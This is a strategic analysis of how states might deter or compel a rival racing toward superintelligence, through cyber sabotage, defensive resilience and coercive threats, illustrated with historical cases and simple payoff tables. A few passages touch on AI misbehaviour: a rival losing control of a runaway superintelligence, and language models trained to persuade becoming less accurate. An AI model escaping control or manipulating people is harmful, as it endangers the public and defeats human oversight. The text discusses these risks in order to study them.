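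Secrecy also causes problems inside the deterring state. Few American officials have access to all of the government's secret programmes. Participants in classified war games may hear only that a capability exists and will work, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust". A leader who doesn't know what the intelligence services can do could easily threaten too much or too little when negotiating with a rival.

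### Brandishing a cyberattack

*Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013), a RAND study, examines how a state might show off its ability to attack computers. Harris (2013), a journalist who covered the study, reports that a successful display would establish that the state can attack, that it might do so in particular circumstances and that the attack would hurt. The most obvious method is to break into an enemy's system, deliberately leave a sign of the intrusion and hope that someone tells the country's leaders.

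Breaking into a system is much easier than making it fail at a chosen moment, and the skills needed vary from target to target. But Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a summary of the study, notes that a target may not be able to tell the difference, so an intrusion may still frighten it. Repeated intrusions through different weaknesses would be more convincing than a single one, which the target could attribute to luck.

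A display could also make a government distrust its own equipment. If a racing state suspected that someone had tampered with its training data, it might spend months checking the data, or hesitate to use the finished model in weapons. The saboteur would not have to reveal a real weakness, or even have found one. But the same suspicion could also lead the developer to improve its security everywhere, which would remove real weaknesses. Libicki concludes that brandishing is no panacea and could backfire.

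Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, gives another reason for doubt. Neither side can predict a cyberattack's effects well, partly because the harm depends on how quickly the victim recovers. Leaders tempted to take a big risk are usually optimistic, so they may assume a cyberattack will fail, though they would find it harder to dismiss an air raid. If two threats have the same expected harm, the more predictable one should therefore deter more. Libicki was writing about punishment, but a government in an AI race could be just as optimistic about surviving sabotage.

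### Why cyberattacks seldom change a government's mind

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11, or 4 per cent, appear to have won even a temporary political concession. Most of these involved long American counterespionage campaigns, and in all 11 the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats.

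This is much lower than the success rates for sanctions and nuclear threats, but the comparison is unfair. Many of the 272 operations were espionage, which can succeed without any concession from the target. Only about 40 tried to damage or destroy something. The data are better evidence that states rarely use cyberattacks for serious coercion than that serious attempts fail 96 per cent of the time.

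Past cyberattacks have had mixed results. Russia disrupted a satellite communications network at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Its later cyberattacks mostly hit public services and energy companies, according to a Carnegie Endowment study, and Ukraine kept fighting. North Korea had more success in 2014, when it attacked Sony Pictures over a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the attack did $80 million in damage, changed the film's release and reduced its audience, while the American sanctions that followed were mostly symbolic. The Sony case is relevant because private companies also run the American AI projects, but a film is worth far less than superintelligence.

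Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) argue in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* that cyberattacks have a poor record of coercion partly because most do little harm, and that harm is often reversible. Leaders also tend to choose cyberattacks to avoid a more demanding response, which the target may take as a sign of weak resolve. But bombing and sanctions often fail to coerce too, so Lonergan and Poznansky think both enthusiasts and sceptics expect too much of cyberattacks.

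A state that relies on denial needs its rival's project to fail, but does not need the rival to concede. The record of sabotage is also discouraging. For example, American cyber operations against North Korea's missile tests did not stop the country from developing missiles.

### Ways around the problem

The simplest solution is to rely on a general reputation. Libicki argues that a state need not name a target or a method if others know that it can carry out impressive attacks and might be angry enough to launch one. The United States has such a reputation, thanks to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden and to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. A state can maintain this reputation without revealing any access it currently has. But being able to break into computers in general does not guarantee access to a particular laboratory, and even the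 attacker cannot be sure of getting in until it tries. A developer that has just rebuilt its security may think that old successes against other targets are weak evidence that it is vulnerable.

A state can also prove its ability by giving up one of its secrets. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, suggest privately telling a rival's leaders about a weakness in their systems that they don't know about. The rival learns that the sender probably has other methods at least as good. Giving up a valuable secret also shows that the sender is serious, and the secret's value indicates how much the sender cares about the dispute. Because the message is private, the rival can back down without public embarrassment.

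However, the rival might conclude that the sender has just used up its best method, and the repair might also close several other routes. Neuman and Poznansky also doubt that such threats could win anything very important. In their example, the United States would not give up Hawaii to prevent a power cut. In an AI race, the sender would also be helping its rival protect the project.

Hinting at access gives away less. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, partly to warn Moscow against interfering in the 2018 congressional elections. *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion* (Jensen, 2019) notes that the code showed that American hackers could get in, but not that Washington would risk cutting off the power in a nuclear-armed country. The disclosure also gave Russia a chance to find the code and strengthen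 its networks. China could learn from the disclosure too, because many countries use similar hardware and software. If the leaks were accurate, the military had not told the president about the operation, so the warning may have been weak evidence of what the president was willing to do.

A state with many independent methods can afford to lose some. Suppose that each method has a 30 per cent chance of still working when needed, and that any one of them would end the racing state's project for good. Without sabotage, the project has the 60 per cent chance of success used in earlier examples. Now suppose instead that there is also a 40 per cent chance that the developer replaces its whole network and closes every route together:

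| Number of methods | Project's chance of success if the methods are independent | Chance of success if one overhaul could close them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 5 | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 10 | 2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 20 | Less than 0.1 per cent | 24 per cent |

To deter by denial alone, the deterring state had to push the racing state's chance of success below 25 per cent for the smaller prize and 2.5 per cent for the larger one. Ten independent methods would be enough for either. If the methods share a weakness, even 20 are barely enough for the smaller prize and far too few for the larger. New methods may also become harder to find. In a paper for the National Academies, Libicki describes how attackers can run out of good methods and be left with ones that work less often or do damage that is easier to repair.

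Missiles and aircraft do not need such secrecy, because a rival can know roughly where they are and what they can do and still be unable to stop them. But an open attack on a nuclear power risks war, so the rival may doubt that anyone would order it. A deterring state therefore has to choose between threatening an attack it might not carry out and relying on sabotage, which it would probably use but cannot demonstrate to the rival beforehand.

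### The temptation to strike early

Secret access to a rival's computer systems can disappear at any time, perhaps because of a routine software update. Whoever has it therefore has a reason to use it before losing it, even if the rival has not yet crossed a red line.

Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding and closing the route, and an attack would set its project back by six months. After a year, the route has a 28 per cent chance of still being open, so waiting a year would cut the expected setback from six months to 1.7 months.

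But a month's delay may be worth more later. If the rival begins an intelligence recursion that makes research ten times faster, a delay of 1.7 months prevents as much research as a delay of 17 months would have at the earlier pace. With these figures, it is better to wait if the recursion will begin within about 22 months, and to attack now if it is further away. If the monthly chance of discovery were 20 per cent, the cutoff would be about ten months, so an attacker has more reason to attack early when its access is less reliable.

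An attacker that has broken into a network can also use it to collect intelligence, and Jensen notes that an attack often ends this access. For AI, the loss could be serious, which is a good reason to wait, because the deterring state needs information from inside the project to know whether a recursion has begun. An early attack might also hit a project that was never a dash, and a government that suffers sabotage while holding back has less reason to keep holding back.

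Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but reply that the race itself creates this danger and that their proposals, such as inspections and regular talks about red lines, would reduce it. Inspections would help an attacker that was waiting because it was unsure what its rival was doing. They would help less if the attacker was afraid of losing its access, which inspectors might even discover.

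### Whether the victim must know who did it

Wildeford and Delaney object that sabotage, unlike a nuclear attack, is hard to trace, and that AI could make it harder by imitating the methods of another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that denial does not depend on attribution, because a racing state that expects its project to be wrecked has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur might be. Libicki's study supports them. An attacker that wants an enemy to distrust its own networks need not claim responsibility, since the enemy only has to see that the networks are vulnerable.

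Anonymity makes the threat more believable because it reduces the risk of retaliation. Responses to known cyber operations have also been mild. In Valeriano and Jensen's data, only 89 of 272 operations led to a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor.

The victim, however, needs to know that sabotage took place. AI projects often fail for ordinary reasons, and a developer that blames a software bug for a sabotaged training run will fix what it can and try again. The attack will have delayed the developer without making it expect another.

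Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. For this to work, the rival must know which activity prompted the attack and whom to negotiate with, especially if several countries have different red lines. The deterring state could explain in private, but it would lose some anonymity. Sabotage can therefore make a project fail and create a general fear of sabotage without attribution, but attribution matters for bargaining over what the rival must stop doing.

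### How much time sabotage buys

Abecassis's essay for MIRI gives further reasons to think that sabotage would only delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before the run finished. A hardware attack would have to reach many chips, perhaps of different types and under different operators. Once the operators noticed, they could stop the damage from spreading, even just by switching off the power.

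Abecassis cites Stuxnet, which probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The figure is disputed, and press reports in 2011 often put it at about a fifth. The difference may arise partly from whether one counts all installed centrifuges or only those operating. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018), a book on offensive cyber operations, notes that many people credit Stuxnet with slowing Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon. Iran nevertheless continued to enrich uranium.

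The formula from the discussion of chip controls gives a rough idea of what similar damage would do to an AI project. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that the developer does not replace the lost chips beyond its normal purchases:

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if compute doubles each year | Delay if the developer gets no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 11 per cent | 0.8 months | 1.3 months |
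| 20 per cent | 1.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 50 per cent | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 90 per cent | 15 months | 25 months |

The dispute over Stuxnet therefore matters little here, because neither 11 nor 20 per cent would cause a long delay. Actual delays could be longer, since the developer would also have to find the cause and check its other machines. Sabotage is more effective when the developer cannot buy replacements, which is a reason to combine it with chip controls.

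Delays from repeated attacks could accumulate. If each attack delays a project by three months and the deterring state can carry out one every six months, the project runs at half speed. It stops completely only if each delay lasts until the next attack, which becomes harder to achieve as the attacker runs out of methods.

Abecassis saw a similar pattern in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the governments and companies involved in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped, and Abecassis has yet to see even military strikes halt AI development in an exercise. Abecassis admits the sample is small. The outcome also depends on how much damage the organisers allow an attack to do, so the exercises mostly show what informed people expect.

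If both projects slow down equally, neither gains on the other. This does little for a government that fears losing the race, but it gives one that fears losing control of AI more time for safety research. Hendrycks and Khoja want the stand-off to last only some years, so a long enough delay would be a success for them. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending the proposal adds that stealing a model's weights can also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries even though it destroys nothing.

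Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to adapt by rebuilding data centres, moving training elsewhere or spreading it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these measures leave fewer resources for research. That matters more to a company in a close commercial race than to a government willing to spend whatever the project requires.

### AI that repairs its own project

*Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that a frontier project could assign so many AI systems to finding and fixing its security flaws that even a well-resourced intelligence service could no longer get in. AI could also improve surveillance of staff and buildings. The threat of covert sabotage might then weaken as the project became more dangerous. In the earlier example, a route with a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each month had a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year. If AI raised the monthly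 chance of discovery to 50 per cent, the route's chance of lasting a year would fall to about one in 4,000.

AI will help attackers too. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not predict the results, had to work around complicated secrecy rules and lacked enough experts. Of these three obstacles, Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage of experts most. This would make it easier to maintain many different methods of attack, but would do less to make their effects predictable.

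It is unknown whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The racing state has the advantage of better AI and can inspect its own systems. But the attacker needs to find only one serious weakness, and a project that changes its software quickly will keep creating new ones. A state with no frontier AI of its own would probably be the first to lose its ability to sabotage the leader.

### When an open attack becomes tempting

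Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a much worse position later. Better security could therefore make an AI project more likely to suffer a military attack. *Against racing to AGI* describes how a state that can no longer see inside its rival's project might wrongly conclude that a particular data centre is training a dangerous new model, and fire missiles at it.

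A state is most tempted to attack openly when it expects a rival's success to be ruinous and has no quieter way to prevent it. It must also expect to benefit from the delay. In the earlier example of nuclear risk, a deterring state that stood to lose 1,000 might accept a 6 per cent risk of war to end the project. If an attack only reduced the rival's chance of success from 60 to 40 per cent, the acceptable risk would fall to 2 per cent.

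If missiles only delay AI projects, as Abecassis expects, Russia would gain little from an attack, because it could not easily build a competing project in a year or two. Russia might still attack if it expected the delay to lead to an agreement, or if its leaders overestimated the damage their missiles would do.

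## Reducing what a rival would gain from success

States can use payoff denial to prepare for the possibility that a rival finishes its AI project despite sabotage and missile strikes. If they defend themselves well enough, the rival cannot use its superintelligence to disarm, ruin or control them. In the running example, racing stops being worthwhile once the value of success falls from 100 to below about 42, because 0.6 × 42 − 5 is about 20, which is what the rival gets by holding back.

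In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four advantages that enthusiasts expect from AGI: offensive weapons that nobody can resist, defences that can stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. Other states can try to protect themselves from the weapons and the manipulation, but they can do little about growth inside the racing state. Better protection for their own power grids would not stop superintelligence from curing diseases and raising incomes there. Payoff denial alone therefore cannot deter a state if these ordinary benefits are worth more than 42. It can still protect a deterring state that fears domination but could live with a richer rival.

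Suppose the ordinary benefits are worth 10, and the rest of the prize depends on dominating other states. The winner could do this by disarming their nuclear forces, attacking their computers, using biological weapons, manipulating their citizens or wrecking their economies, and any one would be enough. If the whole prize is 100, the chance that at least one method works must be below 35 per cent. Assuming the defences fail independently, the defence against each method must then hold about 92 per cent of the time. If the prize is 1,000, this rises to about 99.4 per cent.

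Assuming that one failure would be enough is harsh. A state whose nuclear weapons survive can still resist conquest when its power grid is down. But those weapons would be much less useful against a slow loss of markets or political influence, because hardly any government would start a nuclear war over either.

### Defences against a stronger attacker

Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike do the most to rule out conquest, and they will probably continue to do so if AI progress takes several years. They also need working command links. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered replacements for the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct nuclear forces if an attack destroyed command centres on the ground. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034, including $79 billion to modernise command, communications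 and warning systems. A much more capable attacker might feed false warnings to the people on board the aircraft instead of attacking it. Modern equipment could make this easier, because it runs more software than the equipment it replaces.

Civilian infrastructure is in a worse position. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. AI can also help defenders. In August 2025, in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, but repaired only 43. A repair protects nobody until operators install it, and a power company may not be able to shut down its control systems whenever an update arrives. A superintelligent attacker could look for the companies that were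 slowest to update.

Biological defence has a similar problem with time. CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccines, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first approval of a Covid-19 vaccine came 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. But an unchecked outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a million-fold in 100 days, and a capable attacker could release several diseases at once or design one to evade the vaccine. Masks and air filters work even before anyone has identified the disease. The racing state would also have to protect its own people from a contagious weapon, which gives it some reason not to use one. Small groups might be less cautious, and Fearon thinks that the leading AI powers share an interest in keeping such weapons from them. However, governments would find it hard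 to monitor the research without obstructing useful medicine.

Resistance to mass persuasion is the hardest of these defences to test. Sweden set up a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022 to counter foreign attempts to mislead the public. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checking might therefore catch some manipulation, but a much more persuasive model might be able to manipulate people without making false claims.

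A winner might also pressure a few hundred officials instead of the public. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that new options for blackmail could favour aggressive states during a period of very fast growth. Fearon expects international cooperation against subversion to be even harder than cooperation against biological weapons. Subversion also weakens a society's ability to act together, which it needs to maintain its other defences.

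An economy can absorb shocks better if it has spare capacity and people who can take over when AI systems fail. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) proposes keeping a reserve of people who can do essential jobs. If employers assume that AI will soon take over these jobs permanently, they may stop training replacements, and the skills could disappear. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

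RAND has also used games to examine economic disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 of them to identify what participants thought governments should prepare before a crisis. Such preparations could help a country through a sudden loss of AI services, but they would help less if the winner could make nearly everything more cheaply for decades.

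### Staying close behind

A state can also stay close enough to its rival to copy each advance before the rival can exploit it, which reduces what the rival gains. Mueller thinks China might prefer this to attacking American projects, and Chinese models have recently been only about seven months behind.

Pimpale estimates that turning a sufficient AI lead into a disarming nuclear strike would take two to five years. This suggests that a seven-month lag might be safe, because the follower would have its own superintelligence well before the weapons were ready. But if superintelligence made the work ten times faster, two years would shrink to about ten weeks. Factories and satellite launches would probably not speed up that much, though cyberweapon design might.

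A follower can match the leader's models and still fall behind economically. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. A lead can grow in three ways:

- Better AI speeds up AI research, as in an intelligence recursion.
- Wider use produces data that improves the AI.
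- Income from AI pays for more chips, which produce more income.

A leader that reinvests its income can keep growing even if the follower copies its technology fairly easily. This is a problem for China, which has much less compute than the United States even though the gap between their models is small.

In an essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports simulations of 4,000 combinations of assumptions. Between 40 and 60 per cent ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. AI that improved AI contributed to 96 per cent of those outcomes. The median time to reach a hundredfold gap was about ten years when the lead came from AI improving AI and 14.5 years when it came from accumulated income and hardware. A few of the faster cases took three years.

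These percentages show how often the result appears across the chosen assumptions, so they are not real-world probabilities. The model also assumes that AI can replace any worker and that its owners can control it. The model measures income rather than military power, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have working nuclear weapons.

Sytsma also tested the effect of the follower trying to slow the leader's research and limit its ability to expand. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in over 90 per cent of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12 per cent of those driven by an intelligence explosion. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. Because these measures go beyond copying and interfere with the leader's project, the results do not show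 that following closely would work as well.

Following a leader closely can make a race more dangerous. A project that is seven months ahead may skip safety tests to keep its lead, and the follower may skip them to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries willing to take such shortcuts could pull ahead of more careful ones.

### Accelerating defence

Governments could speed up the technologies that protect people from AI instead of slowing AI itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. Buterin argued that some inventions make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that society should deliberately favour the defensive ones. The essay's examples included cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, secure software and tools for judging whether online claims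 are true.

This strategy appeals to a deterring state because companies, charities and allied governments can build these things without the rival's agreement. It also uses the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. If a leading developer finds that its new model can break into most hospital networks, it can use the model to help hospitals repair the flaws before other developers catch up.

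This is less reassuring if the leading developer belongs to the rival, because the deterring state would then have to defend itself with weaker AI than the attacker's. Defensive work can also help attackers. A system that finds software flaws for repair can find them just as well for an attack, and a laboratory studying vaccines may learn how to evade them. Defensive acceleration is most convincing for equipment with little use in an attack, such as air filters, backup generators and protective clothing.

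### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Two RAND proposals turn these measures into a national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, respond to the danger that governments will race because they expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The name echoes nuclear planning, in which a force had to "ride out" an enemy's attack and still be able to respond. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

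One half of the strategy, countering a rival's new weapons, is payoff denial because it reduces what the rival can gain from them. The other half, protecting American data centres, makes sabotage less likely to succeed. It reduces the rival's gain only indirectly, by keeping the United States close enough to compete.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique posted on a blog, says the strategy calls for a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would look for dangerous military uses of AI abroad and speed up work on countermeasures. According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by doubting that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI while expecting it to spot dangerous applications in time. The contradiction is smaller than the critique suggests, because a new missile defence needs factories, tests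 and launches that other states can see, while a training run for AGI may look like any other. But the criticism is fair for cyberweapons and persuasion, which a rival could prepare without building anything visible.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls the other strategy "Resilient Equilibrium". It would centre on a large programme of national resilience, combined with pledges not to attack a rival's AI progress, better intelligence and continued investment in AI. To build resilience, the United States would disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, train the public, prepare for disaster recovery and practise running essential services with damaged systems.

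Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. In Mazarr's view, mutual assured AI malfunction reverses this because each side stays ready to strike first. A resilient state does not need to stop its rival's project at exactly the right moment, so it can wait when the evidence is unclear.

The strategy depends on progress being gradual and uneven. Mazarr expects even a very intelligent AI to make uneven progress in biology and strategic decision-making, where chance and complicated interactions limit what anyone can predict. Scientists would still have to check its discoveries and factories would have to make its products, so other states could respond to one advance before the next arrived. Mazarr accepts that leaders might become more willing to attack if a rival could threaten them with defeat by crossing a single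 threshold, but thinks gradual progress will probably be obvious enough to calm them.

### When finishing second pays better

The racing state may also be overestimating what it would gain by winning the race to advanced AI. Brian Jackson of RAND argues that AI will cause frequent accidents as companies and governments connect it to complicated systems that they only partly understand. The winner would then see continuing harm from accidents as well as continuing benefits. A country that adopted the technology later but handled accidents better might eventually gain more.

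Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's. Suppose that each country gets benefits worth 100 a year once it has the technology, and that the runner-up gets it two years later:

| Winner's yearly cost from accidents | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
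| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 12 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | As soon as it starts |

A small advantage in handling accidents therefore matters a great deal only when accidents consume most of the benefits. The calculation also assumes that the winner cannot use its two-year lead to hold back the runner-up, so Jackson's argument is strongest for an ordinary economic race and weakest for one that gives the winner a decisive advantage.

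If leaders accepted the argument, they would be less tempted to dash. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* describes an exercise in which China might reach AGI before the United States. Participants' beliefs about the first mover's advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise relations with China. But Jackson finds that neither the American nor the Chinese national AI strategy treats good risk management as a source of national advantage, so neither government seems to expect the runner-up to win by managing risk well.

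### Paying for protection in advance

Like other means of denial that a state builds in advance, most of these defences are more credible than a threat of war. But Mueller notes that the defender has to spend most of the money before it knows whether an attack will come. Duplicate data centres and strict security checks also slow the defender's own AI work. *Analytical Evaluation Report* says that Frelinger and Mueller repeatedly describe their strategy as relatively cheap, and objects that dispersal, new agencies and protected infrastructure would be a tax on innovation.

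Partial protection may be worth little because, as Mueller warns, an attacker can target whichever weak points remain. A country that spent heavily on protecting its power stations could still lose its water supply. Costs may also rise steeply as defences approach full reliability. In the example with a prize of 1,000, the defender must reduce each defence's failure rate to less than 1 per cent, whereas about 8 per cent was enough for the smaller prize.

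Resilience has a political advantage over most other ways of influencing a rival, because a country that stores vaccines or repairs its software threatens nobody. If both sides build resilience, each has less to fear from losing. In the earlier RAND example of two identical countries, accelerating alone brought a gain of 24 and a loss of 10. If defences on both sides reduce the winner's share from 100 to 75 and raise the loser's from 20 to 45, the gain falls to 9. Each country then does better to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

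Some defences are more threatening to rivals than others. A state with good missile defences, for example, can attack with less fear of retaliation. *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that Beijing might see American efforts to protect infrastructure as preparation for a breakout. Dispersed and fortified data centres are the most likely to raise this suspicion, because they protect a breakout attempt as well as they protect ordinary research. They would also undermine mutual assured AI malfunction, a form of deterrence for which Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay exposed to sabotage. A government could avoid much of this problem by protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command links before its own AI laboratories.

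### A runaway system and a fast recursion

Payoff denial does not stop a rival from losing control of its superintelligence. It may even increase the danger if a government that trusts its own defences puts less effort into restraining the rival. If the rival did lose control, the attacker would be the AI itself rather than a state. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities and citizens to lose, but a runaway AI might have neither.

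Resilience would be more useful against the smaller accidents and attacks that Mazarr expects to come first. Governments can practise for these. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of senior American security officials had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Cleaner air and backup power would also save lives whether a person or an AI caused the emergency.

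A fast recursion would leave little time to add defences. The main objection to the Rideout strategy in *Analytical Evaluation Report* is that if AI improves itself quickly enough, a state that rides out the first shock may only postpone its decline. Sytsma's 12 per cent success rate against intelligence explosions supports the concern, although Sytsma tested economic countermeasures rather than vaccines or submarines. New submarines take years to build and a recursion might last only months, so a government that waited for clear evidence of one would probably have to rely on the nuclear forces, stockpiles and trained workers it already had, along with any software it could repair in time.

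## Compelling a rival to halt a project under way

Frontier AI projects are already running in the United States and China, so a government that wants one stopped has to make its rival give up a project it already has. This is compellence, and most strategists think it is harder than deterrence, which here would mean discouraging the rival from starting. Sabotage will probably only delay a determined project, so a lasting halt needs the rival's cooperation.

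### Why stopping is harder than not starting

*The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, explains the difference between deterring and compelling with two cars. A driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it too fast to stop, but slowly enough for the other driver to get away in time.

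A state that wants to compel a rival must act first, and often has to keep hurting the rival until it gives in. The state therefore needs a form of pressure that it can bear for that long itself. A state can threaten nuclear war to protect a border because nothing happens if the threat works. A threat of nuclear war unless a rival closes its laboratories is much harder to believe, because the rival can keep working and wait for the other side to start the war.

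The demand also needs a deadline, or the target can always promise to comply later. If the deadline is too short, the target cannot comply even if it wants to. Suppose an intelligence recursion would take six months to produce superintelligence, and rivals need two months to be sure it has begun. If the target government then needs two months to make its companies stop, and inspectors need one to confirm that they have, only one month is left for threats and negotiation.

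A target's compliance is publicly visible, which gives it a reason to resist. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe, but it could hardly claim that it had already planned to remove its missiles from Cuba. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, reviews other explanations for resistance, including that giving in may invite further demands and that people tend to mind losing something they have more than failing to gain it.

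Past investment makes a halt less attractive too. In the running example, expected punishment had to exceed 35 before the project began. Now suppose the project is nearly finished, and that stopping would cost the government 10 in lost reputation:

| | Before the project starts | When it is nearly finished |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Cost still to pay | 5 | 1 |
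| Value of carrying on | 55 | 79 |
| Value of stopping | 20 | 10 |
| Expected punishment needed | 35 | 69 |

The necessary punishment almost doubles, even though the prize is still 100. An offer worth 30 to the racing state would reduce the necessary punishment to 39.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy partly avoided the problem of moving first. The US Navy surrounded the island, which left the next move to the Soviet government. It had about two days to decide whether its ships would risk a collision. The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. The threat also did not work alone, because Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

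Cutting off supplies can have a similar effect. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against American wishes, and Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they withdrew. They did, because the army could not function without those supplies. Withholding chips until a rival halts its AI project would apply the same kind of pressure, but much more slowly, because the rival's existing chips would keep working.

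### When a threat is both

The game theorist Robert Powell has cautioned that deterrence and compellence are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction depends largely on what each side regards as the status quo. Sechser describes a dispute among scholars over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington thought it was deterring an attack on Taiwan, but Beijing could equally say that the threats were compelling it to accept the division of its country.

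Sechser distinguishes compellence from deterrence by asking whether the target would have to change anything material. In 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to send troops into North Korea. Washington had already approved the operation, so some scholars call the warning compellent. Sechser does not, because the troops had not yet crossed the border.

By this test, a demand to shut down a working AI project is compellence and a demand not to begin an intelligence recursion is deterrence. A racing state gains an advantage by finishing quickly, because once it has a superintelligence, it only needs to deter others from attacking, while they have to compel it to give the system up.

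### How often compellent threats succeed

Sechser collected 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann defined success more strictly in their later study of nuclear blackmail, so their success rates were lower.

| Threats | Full compliance |
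|---|---|
| All | 87 of 210 (41 per cent) |
| By the side with higher military spending | 59 of 163 (36 per cent) |
| By the side with lower military spending | 28 of 47 (60 per cent) |
| With a show of force | 81 of 162 (50 per cent) |
| Without a show of force | 6 of 48 (12.5 per cent) |

Surprisingly, stronger states did worse, which *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes to the target's concern for its reputation. A small country that gives in to a powerful one has reason to expect another demand. The paper argues that the stronger state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but that its strength makes it worse at judging how much the target needs. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) finds that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and attributes much of this failure to targets' fear that they will suffer even if they comply.

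These are simple comparisons, so other explanations are possible. A weak state may make threats only when it cares a great deal and has good reason to expect success, while a strong one can risk a threat that fails. Sechser's data set also has few cases of the kind that matters most for AI, since only 20 of its 242 pairs of states consist of two major powers.

Two earlier studies found that deterrent threats made on behalf of another country worked 59 and 50 per cent of the time. Sechser found a lower rate for compellent threats, 41 per cent, but calls the comparison tentative because governments facing compellent threats may differ from those facing deterrent ones.

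Suppose that 100 governments are considering a forbidden project. Half are cautious and obey a threat 80 per cent of the time, and the other half are stubborn and obey 20 per cent of the time. A deterrent threat stops 50 of the 100. Of the 50 that go ahead, 40 are stubborn. If a second threat works as well on each type as the first, it stops only 16 of these 50, or 32 per cent. Compellence would look much harder than deterrence even though the threat was just as effective on each type.

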